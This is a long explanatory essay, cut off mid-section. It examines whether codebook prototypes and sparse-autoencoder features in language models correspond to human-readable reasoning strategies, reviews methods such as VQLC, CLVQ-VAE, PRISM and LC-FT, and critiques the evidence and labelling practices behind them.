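# Do learned discrete prototypes in language models correspond to human-readable reasoning strategies?

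## What is a discrete latent prototype, and when would it count as a reasoning strategy?

A discrete latent prototype is one vector in a codebook, a finite set of vectors that a neural network learns in training and uses to replace, summarise or add to its internal states. Engineers have compressed signals with codebooks since the early 1980s. More recently, researchers have fitted them to language models, partly to make the models cheaper to run and partly to find internal units that a person can read. Some have described these units as strategies for solving problems. This is a strong claim, because it implies that the same prototype appears whenever the model solves a problem in a particular way, whatever the problem is about and however the solution is worded.

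### Hidden states and the codebook

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a hidden state, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for every token position. It does this by transforming the hidden states from the layer below. The model then uses the top layer's hidden states to compute a probability for every possible next token.

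People can read a model's tokens but not its hidden states. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that compute in latent vectors, notes that the individual numbers have no straightforward counterpart in meaning. This matters more as models do part of their reasoning in these vectors and write out little besides the answer, because readers can't check reasoning that isn't written out. If a few prototypes stood for known strategies, a person could look up which one the model was applying, but naming prototypes after strategies would mislead if they stand for something else.

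Part of the difficulty is the form of the vectors. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) points out that one hidden state mixes many pieces of information, and that no feature is ever completely off because the numbers vary continuously. A codebook instead limits the model to choosing from a short list of vectors.

For example, suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and the codebook holds four prototypes, A = (2, 0), B = (0, 2), C = (−2, 0) and D = (0, −2). If the model computes the hidden state (1.6, 0.9), its distance to A is √(0.4² + 0.9²), or about 0.98. The distances to B, D and C are 1.94, 3.31 and 3.71. A is nearest, so (2, 0) replaces (1.6, 0.9), and the difference between them, (−0.4, 0.9), is lost. Another hidden state, (1.7, −0.8), is also nearest to A and becomes (2, 0) too. The second coordinates of the two states had opposite signs, but later computation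 that receives only the prototype cannot recover that difference. The prototype preserves only a choice of one out of four, which is two bits of information.

This procedure is vector quantization. Given prototypes $e_1, \dots, e_K$, the network finds $k = \arg\min_j \lVert h - e_j \rVert$ and passes on $e_k$ in place of $h$. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) made the method prominent in deep learning. It describes networks trained to compress images and speech using codebooks of 512 prototypes, or nine bits per choice, and to reconstruct the original from those choices. The reconstructed speech kept the words but changed the intonation, although the network had been given no labels for either. A codebook can therefore preserve content while discarding the manner of delivery. A codebook in a language model might similarly preserve the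 method of a solution and discard its phrasing, but it could as easily do the reverse.

### Choosing, mixing and grading

Papers use "codebook", "discrete" and "activation" for quite different operations, and these differences affect what a prototype could mean.

Tamkin and colleagues use hard selection. They compare the hidden state with every prototype by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths, then keep the k most similar prototypes and add them up without weights. In the toy case, the similarity of h is 0.87 to A and 0.49 to B, so k = 1 gives (2, 0) and k = 2 gives (2, 2). The similarities are used only to choose the prototypes. The network has to work with these coarse replacements for its hidden states, so the researchers fine-tune it with the codebooks in place, and they acknowledge that anyone who interprets the result is interpreting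 a new network. In a 410-million-parameter model that they trained on Wikipedia articles, using eight active prototypes in each codebook lowered next-token accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the same as an ordinary 160-million-parameter model.

Soft attention over a codebook looks similar on the page. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Thinking for Large Language Models*, insert a few extra vectors, which they call thinking tokens, at one of the model's layers to guide its answer. They compute them as

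$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QW_q (CW_k)^\top}{\sqrt{H}}\right), \qquad T = A\,(CW_v)\,W_o .$$

Here C is the codebook of 512 prototypes, Q is a small set of learned query vectors, H is the length of a hidden state, and the W's are learned matrices. The softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to one, so each thinking token in T is a weighted blend of all 512 prototypes. If we leave out the matrices and give the toy prototypes A to D weights of 0.55, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10, the blend is (1.0, 0.4), which doesn't match any of the prototypes. Other weights could produce any other point inside the square formed by the four prototypes.

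So a finite set of prototypes can produce infinitely many blends. Zheng and colleagues call the codebook entries discrete and the thinking tokens continuous. The proportions of a blend can carry information that no single prototype carries. Van den Oord and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to train with a softened version of quantization. The decoder learned to undo the softening, "so that no actual quantisation took place". The formula above is also incomplete. All inputs share the same queries, and the codebook stays fixed after training, so the formula by itself would give every problem the same weights, but Zheng and colleagues plot activations that differ from problem to problem.

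Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) come from a neighbouring line of work. An SAE is a separate small network that rebuilds a hidden state from a few active features out of a large stock. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, write the rebuilt state as $\hat h = b + Dz$, where the columns of D are the feature directions, z holds the activations and b is a constant offset. Training minimises

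$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z),$$

the rebuilding error plus a penalty that keeps most activations at or near zero. Give an SAE four features that point the same way as the toy prototypes, and it can write h as 0.8 × A + 0.45 × B, which is exactly (1.6, 0.9). In this case nothing is lost, because the strengths 0.8 and 0.45 hold what hard selection threw away.

The activation strengths also need interpreting. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) describe a feature from a close relative of the SAE, trained to predict a model component's output from its input. In the top 70% of its activation range, the feature fires inside Python docstrings, but at lower strengths it fires in all sorts of contexts. When they forced every activation to zero or one, the average feature became easier to explain. However, reconstruction got worse,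 and the new networks had more features that fired almost constantly with no readable pattern, in one case on over half of all tokens. After weighting by how often each feature fired, the graded features were slightly easier to explain than the binary ones. Making units discrete may therefore just move the unreadable activity into features that fire very often.

The prototypes of Tamkin and of Zheng also differ from SAE features in that they are part of the model's own computation. Researchers train an SAE on recorded hidden states with the language model frozen, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes. The analyst computes the SAE's features, and the model does not need them to run.

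### One sum, two strategies

Suppose two solvers add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The first keeps a running total (1 + 2 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6, 6 + 4 = 10, and so on) and reaches 5050 after 99 additions. The second pairs numbers from opposite ends (1 + 100 = 101, 2 + 99 = 101, and so on), which gives 50 pairs and a total of 50 × 101 = 5050. They reach the same answer by different strategies. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (Altabaa and Lafferty, 2026) uses "strategy" to mean "the broad procedure used to generate a solution", as distinct from the solution's wording or formatting.

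A strategy is also distinct from a problem class, which is a group of problems on the same subject. For example, pairing terms from opposite ends works in trigonometry as well as for arithmetic series. In the sum sin² 1° + sin² 2° + … + sin² 89°, the first and last terms add up to 1, as does each pair moving inward. The 44 pairs and the middle term, sin² 45° = 0.5, give a total of 44.5. The strategy also doesn't depend on the task, meaning the common format of a dataset, since a solver can pair terms in a multiple-choice test or in an open question. It doesn't depend on wording either, so a solver keeping a running total can write "now add four" or "6 + 4 = 10".

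How finely to divide strategies is a matter of judgement. For example, someone can sum the numbers from 1 to 100 by writing the series backwards under itself, adding the two rows to get 100 × 101, and halving the result. This could count as pairing or as a separate strategy. Either choice is fine, as long as the researcher makes it before looking at the prototypes. Otherwise, the researcher could find a description narrow enough to match almost any pattern of activity.

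### Four claims about a prototype

Suppose a researcher trains a codebook in a model that solves mathematics problems, and one prototype catches her eye because it was active while the model paired terms. She could claim any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

1. The prototype recurs: it is active on many separate inputs.
2. It is class-consistent: it is active on problems of one class more than on others, beyond what chance and base rates explain.
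3. It follows the strategy: it is active when the model pairs terms and inactive when it doesn't, with subject and wording varied.
4. The model uses it to carry out the pairing.

A prototype can recur often without reflecting any structure in the hidden states. If a codebook assigns each of 1,000 hidden states to one of four prototypes, at least one prototype must receive 250 or more, even if the states are pure noise. The minimum evidence is a count of how often the prototype recurs on fresh inputs. It also helps to retrain the codebook from a different random start and check whether a matching prototype appears. Even a match establishes little about what the prototype means. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue similarly that an SAE feature's reappearance in a second training run does not validate the description somebody has given it.

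Testing whether a prototype is class-consistent requires comparing its activation rates across classes. If a test set has 800 algebra problems and 200 derivatives, a prototype that is active on 60% of each carries no information about the class. But 480 of the 600 problems that activate it are algebra, so a researcher who reads a sample of them could easily name it the algebra prototype. Researchers can avoid this mistake by computing the activation rate within each class on held-out problems and comparing the gap between the rates with the gaps that arise when the class labels are shuffled at random.

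Papers most easily skip the step of showing that a prototype tracks a strategy rather than a class of problem. Zheng and colleagues found that algebra problems and derivative problems activate different regions of their codebook, and concluded that the model had learned "reusable, class-consistent strategy prototypes". But algebra and derivatives are subjects. Solvers tend to rearrange equations in algebra and apply differentiation rules to derivatives, so strategy varies with subject in the data, as does notation. A prototype that responds to the subject, or only to the symbols of calculus, would produce the same pattern. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher has to vary subject, strategy and notation one at a time. The table shows the expected activity of three hypothetical prototypes, each of which follows a single property of the solution.

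| Solution | Prototype for number series | Prototype for symbolic notation | Prototype for pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 by running total, in symbols | active | active | inactive |
| 1 to 100 by pairing, in symbols | active | active | active |
| 1 to 100 by pairing, in words | active | inactive | active |
| Squared sines by pairing, in symbols | inactive | active | active |

The evidence is also stronger if the prototype becomes active before the method appears in the text. If it becomes active only after the model has written "1 + 100 = 101", it may be responding to that text.

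A prototype could pass all of these tests and still have no effect on what the model does. Hidden states contain information that later layers never use, and an analyst can still find it there. This is an obvious worry with SAE features, but it also applies to prototypes that are part of the model's computation. Tamkin and colleagues, for instance, put their codebooks on side branches and leave intact the main channel that carries information from layer to layer, so a strategy could bypass the codebook. Showing that the model uses a prototype requires an intervention. If an analyst inserts the pairing prototype when the model would otherwise keep a running total, the model should switch to pairing, still arrive at 5050, and do no worse on unrelated tasks. Deleting the prototype should make pairing rarer or cause it to fail.

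Interventions can make it look as if a model uses a prototype when it doesn't, or miss a prototype that it does use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example of the first error, published by Makelov and co-authors in 2024, in which an edit combined two components. One correlated with a concept but had no effect on the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The combined edit changed the model's answer through a route that the model had not been using before the edit. The second error can occur when a model has two routes to the same procedure, because it may go on pairing terms after a researcher deletes a prototype it was using. A convincing test therefore compares the edit with one of equal size that should have no effect, inserts values that occur naturally when the model pairs terms, and checks for other routes to the same output.

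## How are prototypes found in hidden states and given names?

To find prototypes, researchers either build a codebook into a language model and train the model to use it, or fit a codebook to hidden states recorded from an unmodified model. Both methods produce numbered but unnamed vectors. The names come from a separate procedure, which has its own problems.

### Training a model to work through a codebook

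Each layer of a typical language model has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier token positions, and an MLP block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Tamkin and colleagues put a codebook on the output of every attention head, and in some models on every MLP block as well. Each codebook usually held 10,000 prototypes. With k = 8 active prototypes, the sum that replaces a component's output can carry 91 bits, compared with 4,096 bits for a vector of 1,024 numbers stored at four bits each.

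Training starts from an ordinary pretrained model and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(C(a),\ \mathrm{sg}[a]\big).$$

The first term is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. The second, with λ = 1, is the mean squared difference between a component's output a and its replacement C(a). Cosine similarity ignores length, so without this term the prototypes could grow until training became unstable. The symbol sg (stop-gradient) means that training treats a as a constant, so this term moves the prototypes towards the model's outputs and not the other way round. Choosing the top k is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient, so the researchers pass the gradient to the chosen prototypes and none to the rest.

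The model has to change a good deal for this to work. When the researchers froze the original weights of the 410-million-parameter model and trained only the codebooks, next-token accuracy was 31%, compared with about 46% when they trained the whole network. They did not tune each variant exhaustively, but the large gap suggests that training reorganises the network around the codebook.

The loss in accuracy also depends on where the codebooks are placed. With 64 active prototypes per attention head, the same model reached 48.4%, against 50.5% without codebooks. With 100 active prototypes per MLP block, it reached 42.5%. Splitting each MLP output into 16 pieces, each with its own codebook, raised this to 48.5%. A one-layer model trained on children's stories lost no accuracy with codebooks on its MLP block. Codebooks made generation 34% to 69% slower in the models the researchers timed.

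### A test with known hidden states

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model should contain, so Tamkin and colleagues first tried the method on data whose structure they had designed. They built a finite-state machine, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. Each of its 100 numbered states led to ten others with equal probability. The training text consisted of walks through the machine with every state written as two digits, so that 18, 00, 39 became 1 8 0 0 3 9. To predict the next digit, a model has to identify the current state and the states that can follow it.

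The researchers trained a four-layer model on these walks and examined a version with one active prototype per codebook. Many prototypes matched single states. One, for example, was active on the 0 of state 40. When the researchers used such prototypes as detectors, 97.1% of activations on average fell on the right state. The best single neurons, set to catch the same share of cases, averaged 70.5%. Other prototypes matched a state together with the first digit of the next one. There are 686 such combinations and only 128 neurons in each MLP layer's output, so each combination could not have had its own neuron.

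They then replaced the active prototypes in the MLP codebooks with those of a different state, over 500 random transitions. The model's predictions shifted almost entirely to those appropriate for the new state. Replacing the prototype in a single MLP layer had a much smaller effect, as did replacing the prototypes in all the attention layers. The information about the state was therefore spread over several layers, and no single prototype controlled it.

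This is strong evidence that prototypes can match hidden variables and that a model can use them. However, only 63.7% of the transitions generated by the network with these readable prototypes were valid, compared with 96.8% for the same model without codebooks. With 128 active prototypes per codebook, the figure rose to 95.8%, but a sum of 128 prototypes is much harder to read. In the later layers, several states often shared a prototype, and those states tended to have similar next tokens. The researchers suspect that in these layers the network is shifting from identifying the state to forming its prediction. If so, what a prototype represents depends on its layer.

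The experiment also involves only one strategy, because the model always has to identify the machine's current state and recall its successors. The prototypes track where the model is in the sequence, and they could do this perfectly without distinguishing one procedure from another.

### Topics in natural text

In the models trained on children's stories and Wikipedia articles, Tamkin and colleagues found prototypes for months, names starting with B, units of area and fighting. The match with words was sometimes loose. The fighting prototype could be active on "the" and inactive on "quarrel" beside it, perhaps because the model stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it later. The researchers wrote text-matching rules for a sample of prototypes with simple patterns, and the prototypes matched these rules far more precisely than the best neurons did. But they had chosen prototypes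 that already looked interpretable, and in a summary for the Stanford AI Lab they acknowledge that many in the larger model "appear uninterpretable at a glance".

To test whether the model used any of these prototypes, they tried steering it towards a topic. They looked for prototypes that were active on more than half of the tokens in a passage, then manually selected those whose other passages were on the same topic. They kept the selected prototypes active at every token while the model wrote. In the milder version, the topic prototype replaced only the least similar of the eight active prototypes in each affected codebook, and in the stronger version, copies of it replaced all eight. The table gives the share of texts from the Wikipedia model that mentioned the topic.

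| Topic | No steering | One of eight replaced | All eight replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55% | 75% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90% |
| Songs | 20% | 32.5% | 85% |

The unsteered model continued the opening "The war was fought" by writing about Austria-Hungary and Serbia in 1914. With 18 video-game prototypes switched on, it described a game with one-on-one battles.

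The prototypes clearly affect what the model writes about, but I would put more weight on the milder version, because normal selection always picks eight different prototypes, so the sum of eight copies of one is a vector the network never received in training. The scoring was also crude: it counted any text containing "game" as being about video games, which would include an article on a baseball game. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests only about 40 texts per condition.

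A topic is also very different from a reasoning strategy. Tamkin and colleagues leave sentiment, style and "logical flow" to future work. Of these, logical flow is the closest to what a reasoning strategy would require.

### Fitting a codebook to a finished model

The alternative to retraining is to record hidden states from the original model and compress those. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, do this with a method they call VQLC. A small encoder network turns each recorded hidden state h into a vector z, the nearest prototype e replaces z, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from e. The encoder and decoder learn by minimising

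$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert z - \mathrm{sg}[e] \rVert^2,$$

where ĥ is the rebuilt state and β is 0.25. The second term keeps the encoder's outputs close to the prototypes that replace them. The prototypes themselves follow a running average of the vectors assigned to them. Nothing in this objective involves the language model's predictions, let alone strategies. A difference between hidden states gets its own prototype if that helps to rebuild the states, whether or not the model makes any use of it.

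The procedure resembles K-Means, a standard clustering method that also alternates between assigning points to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. VQLC adds the learned encoder and decoder. Yu and colleagues compared it with K-Means and with hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups and needs to compare every pair of points. Hierarchical clustering took about 3.5 hours on 100,000 token states. It used 229 GB of memory at 200,000 and failed beyond that. VQLC handled 500,000 in nine minutes with 2.5 GB, while K-Means took seven minutes but needed 17.5 GB.

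The advantage in quality is less clear. The researchers tested it on three classification tasks: the sentiment of film reviews, the toxicity of comments and the topic of news articles. For each input, they took the hidden state from which the model makes its decision, found its prototype, and removed the prototype's direction from the state by orthogonal projection, which subtracts the part of a vector that lies along a given direction. For example, removing the direction of (2, 0) from (1.6, 0.9) leaves (0, 0.9). If the direction matters, the model's confidence in its answer should change.

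In Yu and colleagues' main comparison, which covered three models, VQLC produced the largest change in six of nine cases. Its clearest advantage was on toxicity with a Llama model, where confidence changed by 0.123, against 0.080 for hierarchical clustering and 0.050 for K-Means. Many of the other margins were small, and K-Means was ahead on two of the three tasks with RoBERTa, an older model that the researchers had fine-tuned for those tasks.

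This test measures an effect on the model's own output, so it goes beyond a correlation, but it is hard to tell what causes the effect. VQLC represents a concept with the average of similar encoded states. Each state is likely to point in roughly the same direction as that average, so projecting the average out may remove much of that state, including information unrelated to the concept's name. The test is a reasonable way to rank clustering methods, since they all share this feature, but it is much weaker evidence that the model relies on the particular concept an analyst sees in the cluster.

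In the news task, those concepts were subjects such as baseball, football clubs, cancer drugs, telecoms and oil prices, as one would expect when the task is to sort articles by subject. Yu and colleagues say the method still has to be extended to models that generate and reason token by token.

### Prototypes between two layers

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes CLVQ-VAE, an earlier method from the same group that is meant to capture what a model carries forward from one layer to another. The method replaces hidden states from layer 8 with prototypes and trains a decoder to predict the hidden states of layer 12. The objective has the same form as VQLC's, with the layer-12 state as the target and a weight of 0.1 on the second term. During training, the method picks at random among the five nearest prototypes,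 favouring closer ones, to use more of the codebook. Even so, only about half of a 400-prototype codebook was used.

The prototypes are difficult to interpret because the decoder also receives the encoder's outputs from before quantization. It can therefore predict layer 12 well without using the prototypes, so a good prediction doesn't show that the prototypes contain the information that passes between the layers.

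Garg and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing a prototype's direction from the layer-8 state that represents the whole sentence. They then measured how well a separate small classifier, trained on unedited states, performed on the edited ones. They did not pass the edited state through the rest of the model. On film reviews with RoBERTa, the score after editing was 0.08 for CLVQ-VAE and 0.63 for clustering, where lower is better. On toxicity with the same model, clustering did better, scoring 0.56 against 0.65 for CLVQ-VAE.

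If the 0.08 is an accuracy, as the description implies, it is oddly low. A classifier that had lost its information would score around 0.5 on a task with two roughly equal classes. For the classifier to be wrong 92% of the time, the edit must have pushed states to the opposite side of its boundary, which is a large disturbance but not the same as removing a concept.

The control condition is also inconclusive. The researchers removed a random direction and found little effect. RoBERTa's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so a random direction accounts on average for 1/768 of a vector's squared length. The direction of a nearby prototype will usually account for far more. A fairer control would remove an equally large part of the state along a direction unrelated to the label.

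Fourteen annotators also saw word clouds for 19 sentences, made from the tokens assigned to a prototype, and guessed what sentiment the model had predicted. Their guesses matched the model's prediction 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54% with clustering. People could therefore often tell from the prototype which answer the model gave, but they weren't asked how the model had reached it. A word cloud full of praise would be enough to guess "positive".

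### Why a fitted prototype is a readout

Deleting a VQLC or CLVQ-VAE codebook would not change the text the language model produces. A fitted prototype, like an SAE feature, is therefore a readout of the hidden states, however well it groups them. To test whether the model uses the information a prototype summarises, an analyst has to put an edited state back into the model and check whether the output changes as the prototype's name predicts. The projection test for VQLC measures how much the output changes, but not whether the change fits the name. The classifier test for CLVQ-VAE measures neither, because it never returns the edited state to the model.

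PRISM, a family of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, makes the connection to the output exact by construction. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, place the prototypes after the last layer. Each prototype's activation a is its cosine similarity to the final hidden state z, with negative values set to zero and only the k largest kept. If r is the part of z that the active prototypes leave unexplained, and the matrix W turns hidden states into scores for every possible next token, then

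$$Wz = Wr + \sum_i a_i\,(Wp_i).$$

One can therefore calculate how much each prototype $p_i$ added to each token's score. For the sentence "it can be fixed with a little ___", one prototype raised the score of "bit", a second raised the scores of "help" and "work", and a third raised the scores of "love", "care", "kindness" and "creativity". In the small models studied in detail, deleting the prototype part raised the prediction loss by about 8.1, compared with 0.6 for deleting the remainder.

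Extra training terms pull each prototype towards the hidden states of actual training tokens, so an analyst can also look up the tokens that a prototype resembles. The prototypes match these states more closely when the model is trained with them from scratch. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, such models reached 0.99. When Ley and colleagues added prototypes to an already trained model and fine-tuned it, the best result was 0.47, although the two kinds of model predicted text about equally well.

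The exact accounting covers only the final step. The layers below compute z in the ordinary way, and the formula doesn't explain why z resembles one prototype and not another. If a model selects between keeping a running total and pairing terms, that selection presumably happens in those layers, and the prototypes may show only that the next token is likely to be a number.

### From examples to labels

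To name a prototype, an analyst usually runs text through the model, collects the passages where the prototype is active and looks for what they share. If it is active around "candle", "matches" and "lighters", the analyst might guess that it concerns fire. Codebooks can contain thousands of prototypes, so researchers now often use a language model for this.

Ley and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a short card for each prototype, listing the tokens it favours most and summarising contexts where it is active. The model returned a name and a description, and a second pass sorted the prototypes into categories. The paper describes the results as summaries of "surface behavior", which seems right. A prototype whose card lists "love", "care", "kindness", "effort" and "creativity" could be named "abstract ways to repair something" or "virtues", and the list alone isn't enough to choose between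 them.

Ley and Adebayo (2025) sorted the 16,384 prototypes of their largest model this way in *PRISM*, the first announcement of the project. About 35% dealt with word forms and about 20% with grammatical structure. The rest were mainly subjects, names, numbers and stock phrases. None of the categories covered methods of reasoning. This is only weak evidence that such prototypes are absent, because the categories were meant for a visualisation and the model had learned from general web text. But it gives some idea of how a codebook's capacity is used when the only goal is to predict the next token.

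A label needs a test on examples that the labeller hasn't seen. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a common one for SAE features, which would work equally well for prototypes. A language model writes a description from some examples and then predicts which of M new sequences will activate the feature. If $y_m$ is 1 when the feature is active on sequence m and 0 when it isn't, and $\hat y_m$ is the prediction, the score is

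$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_m = y_m],$$

the share of correct predictions.

This score depends on which sequences are used, because examples with the strongest activations tend to be the easiest to describe. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on randomly chosen text fragments than on a mixture that included the top examples, although the learned features still beat the baselines. A label that fits the strongest activations can therefore fit the rest poorly.

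A good score also doesn't show whether a prototype corresponds to a strategy or a subject. If solutions in the test data pair terms from opposite ends exactly when they sum a number series, the labels "pairs terms from opposite ends" and "sums a number series" get the same score. The labelling model may choose the strategy label just because the researcher asked for strategies.

### Labels for a model that has learned nothing

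In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether good scores require the language model to have learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In some versions they replaced every weight with noise that matched the mean and variance of the trained weights. In others they kept the trained input and output vectors for tokens, or used the model as it was before its first training step. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were the right ones.

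For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control condition, the researchers kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell close to chance. The overlap therefore did not occur because the test gives high scores to everything.

The difference between these conditions explains much of the result. In a network with random weights, each token still has a consistent vector, and the layers transform it in a way that leaves the token identifiable. An SAE can then find a feature that is active on one particular word, and the label "active on this word" will be correct. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. In the random models, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained models the spread increased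 in later layers, as expected if those layers compute something more abstract.

So the labels in the random models could be correct even though the features they described owed nothing to learning, and the score doesn't distinguish such features from abstract ones. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing real in trained models, and they accept that an SAE might be faithfully describing the simple computation that a random network performs. The problem also varies in size between models. The random versions of the smaller Pythia models scored relatively low, and Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bricken and co-authors in which the scores did separate trained from random one-layer models. Other researchers had found that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

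The same control would work for a codebook fitted to a trained model. A researcher could fit VQLC to a model with random weights, label the prototypes in the usual way and count how many received convincing names. If prototypes are supposed to represent strategies, few should receive convincing names here, since a network with random weights has no strategies. If many did, the names would have to come from the words in the examples or from the labelling model.

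### Decoding prototypes into sentences

A different approach is to train a decoder that turns prototypes back into text. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, build their codebook from written solutions to mathematics problems. They render each solution as an image, pass the image through the encoder of a text-recognition system, and replace each of the resulting vectors with the nearest prototype, after adding a little noise so that more prototypes come into use. They then train a decoder to reproduce the original text y from the sequence of prototypes Ĥ by minimising

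$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \hat H).$$

Next, a language model learns to write these prototypes before it answers, as if they were words in its vocabulary. The sequence of prototypes can be up to 20 times shorter than the written solution. The decoder translates this sequence into sentences for a human reader.

Some of the meaning in these sentences comes from the decoder rather than the prototypes. As the formula shows, the decoder predicts each word from both the prototypes and the words so far. After "1 + 100 = 101, 2 + 99 =", a competent decoder can write "101" without using any prototype. The decoder isn't given the problem, so it depends on the prototypes for details such as which numbers to add. It depends on them much less for anything that most solutions have in common, which often includes the strategy. If nearly all the training solutions for a type of problem use the same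 method, the decoder will tend to describe that method even if the language model did something else.

Researchers can measure the decoder's share. They can give it the prototypes from a different problem, Ĥ′, and compute how much less likely the correct text becomes:

$$\log p(y \mid \hat H) - \log p(y \mid \hat H').$$

If the difference is large for the numbers but close to zero for the words that identify the method, the method came from the decoder. Ideally, the second problem would have the same subject but a different strategy.

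The training objective also pushes the codebook to encode wording. The decoder has to reproduce the text exactly, so it needs different prototypes for "now add four" and "6 + 4 = 10", although both can be the same step of the same strategy. The objective would penalise a prototype that represented only the strategy.

In the last stage of training, Chang and colleagues reward the language model when its decoded text leads a second, frozen language model to the right answer. This favors prototypes that decode into sound mathematics. However, the second model also sees the problem and may solve it unaided, in which case a useless text earns the same reward as a good one. Even a helpful text shows only that the prototypes can be translated into a valid solution, since the first model may have reached its own answer another way.

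The decoder translates whole sequences, so it doesn't name individual prototypes. To find out what one prototype contributes, a researcher would have to replace it in many sequences, leave everything else unchanged and record which words in the decoded text change.

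## What is the evidence that a trained codebook holds reasoning strategies?

Zheng and colleagues make the most direct claim, that the prototypes in a trained codebook are reusable strategies. Their method, Latent Codebooks for Fast Thinking (LC-FT), trains a model to solve problems with the help of a codebook. They support the claim with plots of the prototypes' activations, benchmark scores, an ablation (a test that removes one component at a time) and two worked solutions.

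### From written hints to thinking tokens

The best reason to expect strategies in this codebook is the text it learns from. For each training problem, a large model, Qwen-Max, writes a hint of two to five sentences. Zheng and colleagues instruct it to give the general method and the main steps, but not the answer or any specific calculation. They keep a hint if it doesn't leak the answer and a smaller model solves the problem after reading it. If the smaller model fails, Qwen-Max gets a record of the failed attempts and writes a new hint.

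Such hints are much closer to strategies than full written solutions are. However, the instructions also ask Qwen-Max to state the type of problem, and one of the sample hints begins "This is a geometry counting task", so the codebook receives information about subject as well as strategy. The check on the hints is also fairly weak. The smaller model can solve about a fifth of the olympiad test problems without a hint, and on problems it can already solve, almost any hint that doesn't reveal the answer would pass.

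The model blends the codebook's 512 prototypes into 48 thinking tokens for olympiad mathematics and 16 for programming. It places these after the question's hidden states at layer 32. Its base, Qwen3-4B, has 36 layers according to Qwen's model card, so only the last few layers can use the thinking tokens, and the model has already done most of its processing of the question by then. The thinking tokens could still affect the choice of strategy, because the model uses them to predict every token of the solution.

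Training has two stages. In the first, a frozen copy of the language model reads the problem followed by the hint, and the researchers average its hidden states over the hint to get a vector $z_R$. They average the thinking tokens in the same way to get $z_T$, and minimise

$$1 - \cos\big(z_T,\ \mathrm{sg}(z_R)\big)$$

at layer 32 and at later layers. This pulls the thinking tokens towards the direction that the written hint would have produced. In the second stage, the researchers drop the hints and train the model to predict the correct output from the problem and the thinking tokens. They update the codebook and a small number of added weights, called LoRA adapters, from layer 32 onwards.

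Neither stage rewards a prototype for representing a single strategy. The first stage compares only averages over all the thinking tokens, so individual tokens can differ in any way that leaves the average unchanged. Neither stage penalises spreading the weight over all 512 prototypes.

### One set of weights for every problem

In the published formula, the weights A on the prototypes depend only on quantities that stay fixed after training, so a question about logarithms and a question about triangles get the same thinking tokens. A small network called the refiner then adjusts the tokens, but they are its only input, so it can't adapt them to the question.

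If the formula is complete, an engineer could compute the 48 vectors once, save them and delete the codebook without changing the model's solutions. LC-FT would then be a version of prompt tuning, a standard technique in which training adds a few constant vectors to a model's input. Unlike standard prompt tuning, LC-FT adds the vectors at an inner layer and computes them indirectly.

The formula also determines what the first training stage can teach at layer 32. Write $r_i$ for the vector of the hint for problem i, scaled to length one. If the average thinking token t has to be the same for every problem, the average loss over N problems is

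$$1 - \frac{t}{\lVert t\rVert}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i .$$

This is smallest when t points in the direction of the average hint. That direction would represent what all the hints share, such as their style and general problem-solving advice, while anything specific to telescoping products or right triangles would mostly average out.

After layer 32, the thinking tokens can attend to the question and their hidden states start to differ between problems. The model could choose a strategy there, but the choice would come from how the last layers process the question, since every problem started with the same blend of prototypes.

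The code may not match the formula in the paper. Zheng and colleagues describe retrieving guidance at test time, so they may use the question to compute the queries, but the appendix has no other formula. As of April 2026, they had posted only the original September 2025 version of the paper, which has no link to code.

### What the plotted activations could be

The plots show "instance-wise activations", one value per prototype for each problem. The paper doesn't define these values in the main text or the appendix. They can't be the weights in A as published, because those don't vary between problems. Even with a different formula, each olympiad problem would have 48 sets of weights, one per query, and the paper doesn't explain how they are reduced to one value per prototype.

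A plot of this kind could come from any of several quantities. One is based on GainRouter, a separate small classifier that Zheng and colleagues train to decide whether a problem should go to a slower model that reasons at length. GainRouter compares the problem x with each thinking token i and gives the token a weight $\alpha_i(x)$. An analyst could convert these into a weight for each prototype j by computing $\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,A_{ij}$.

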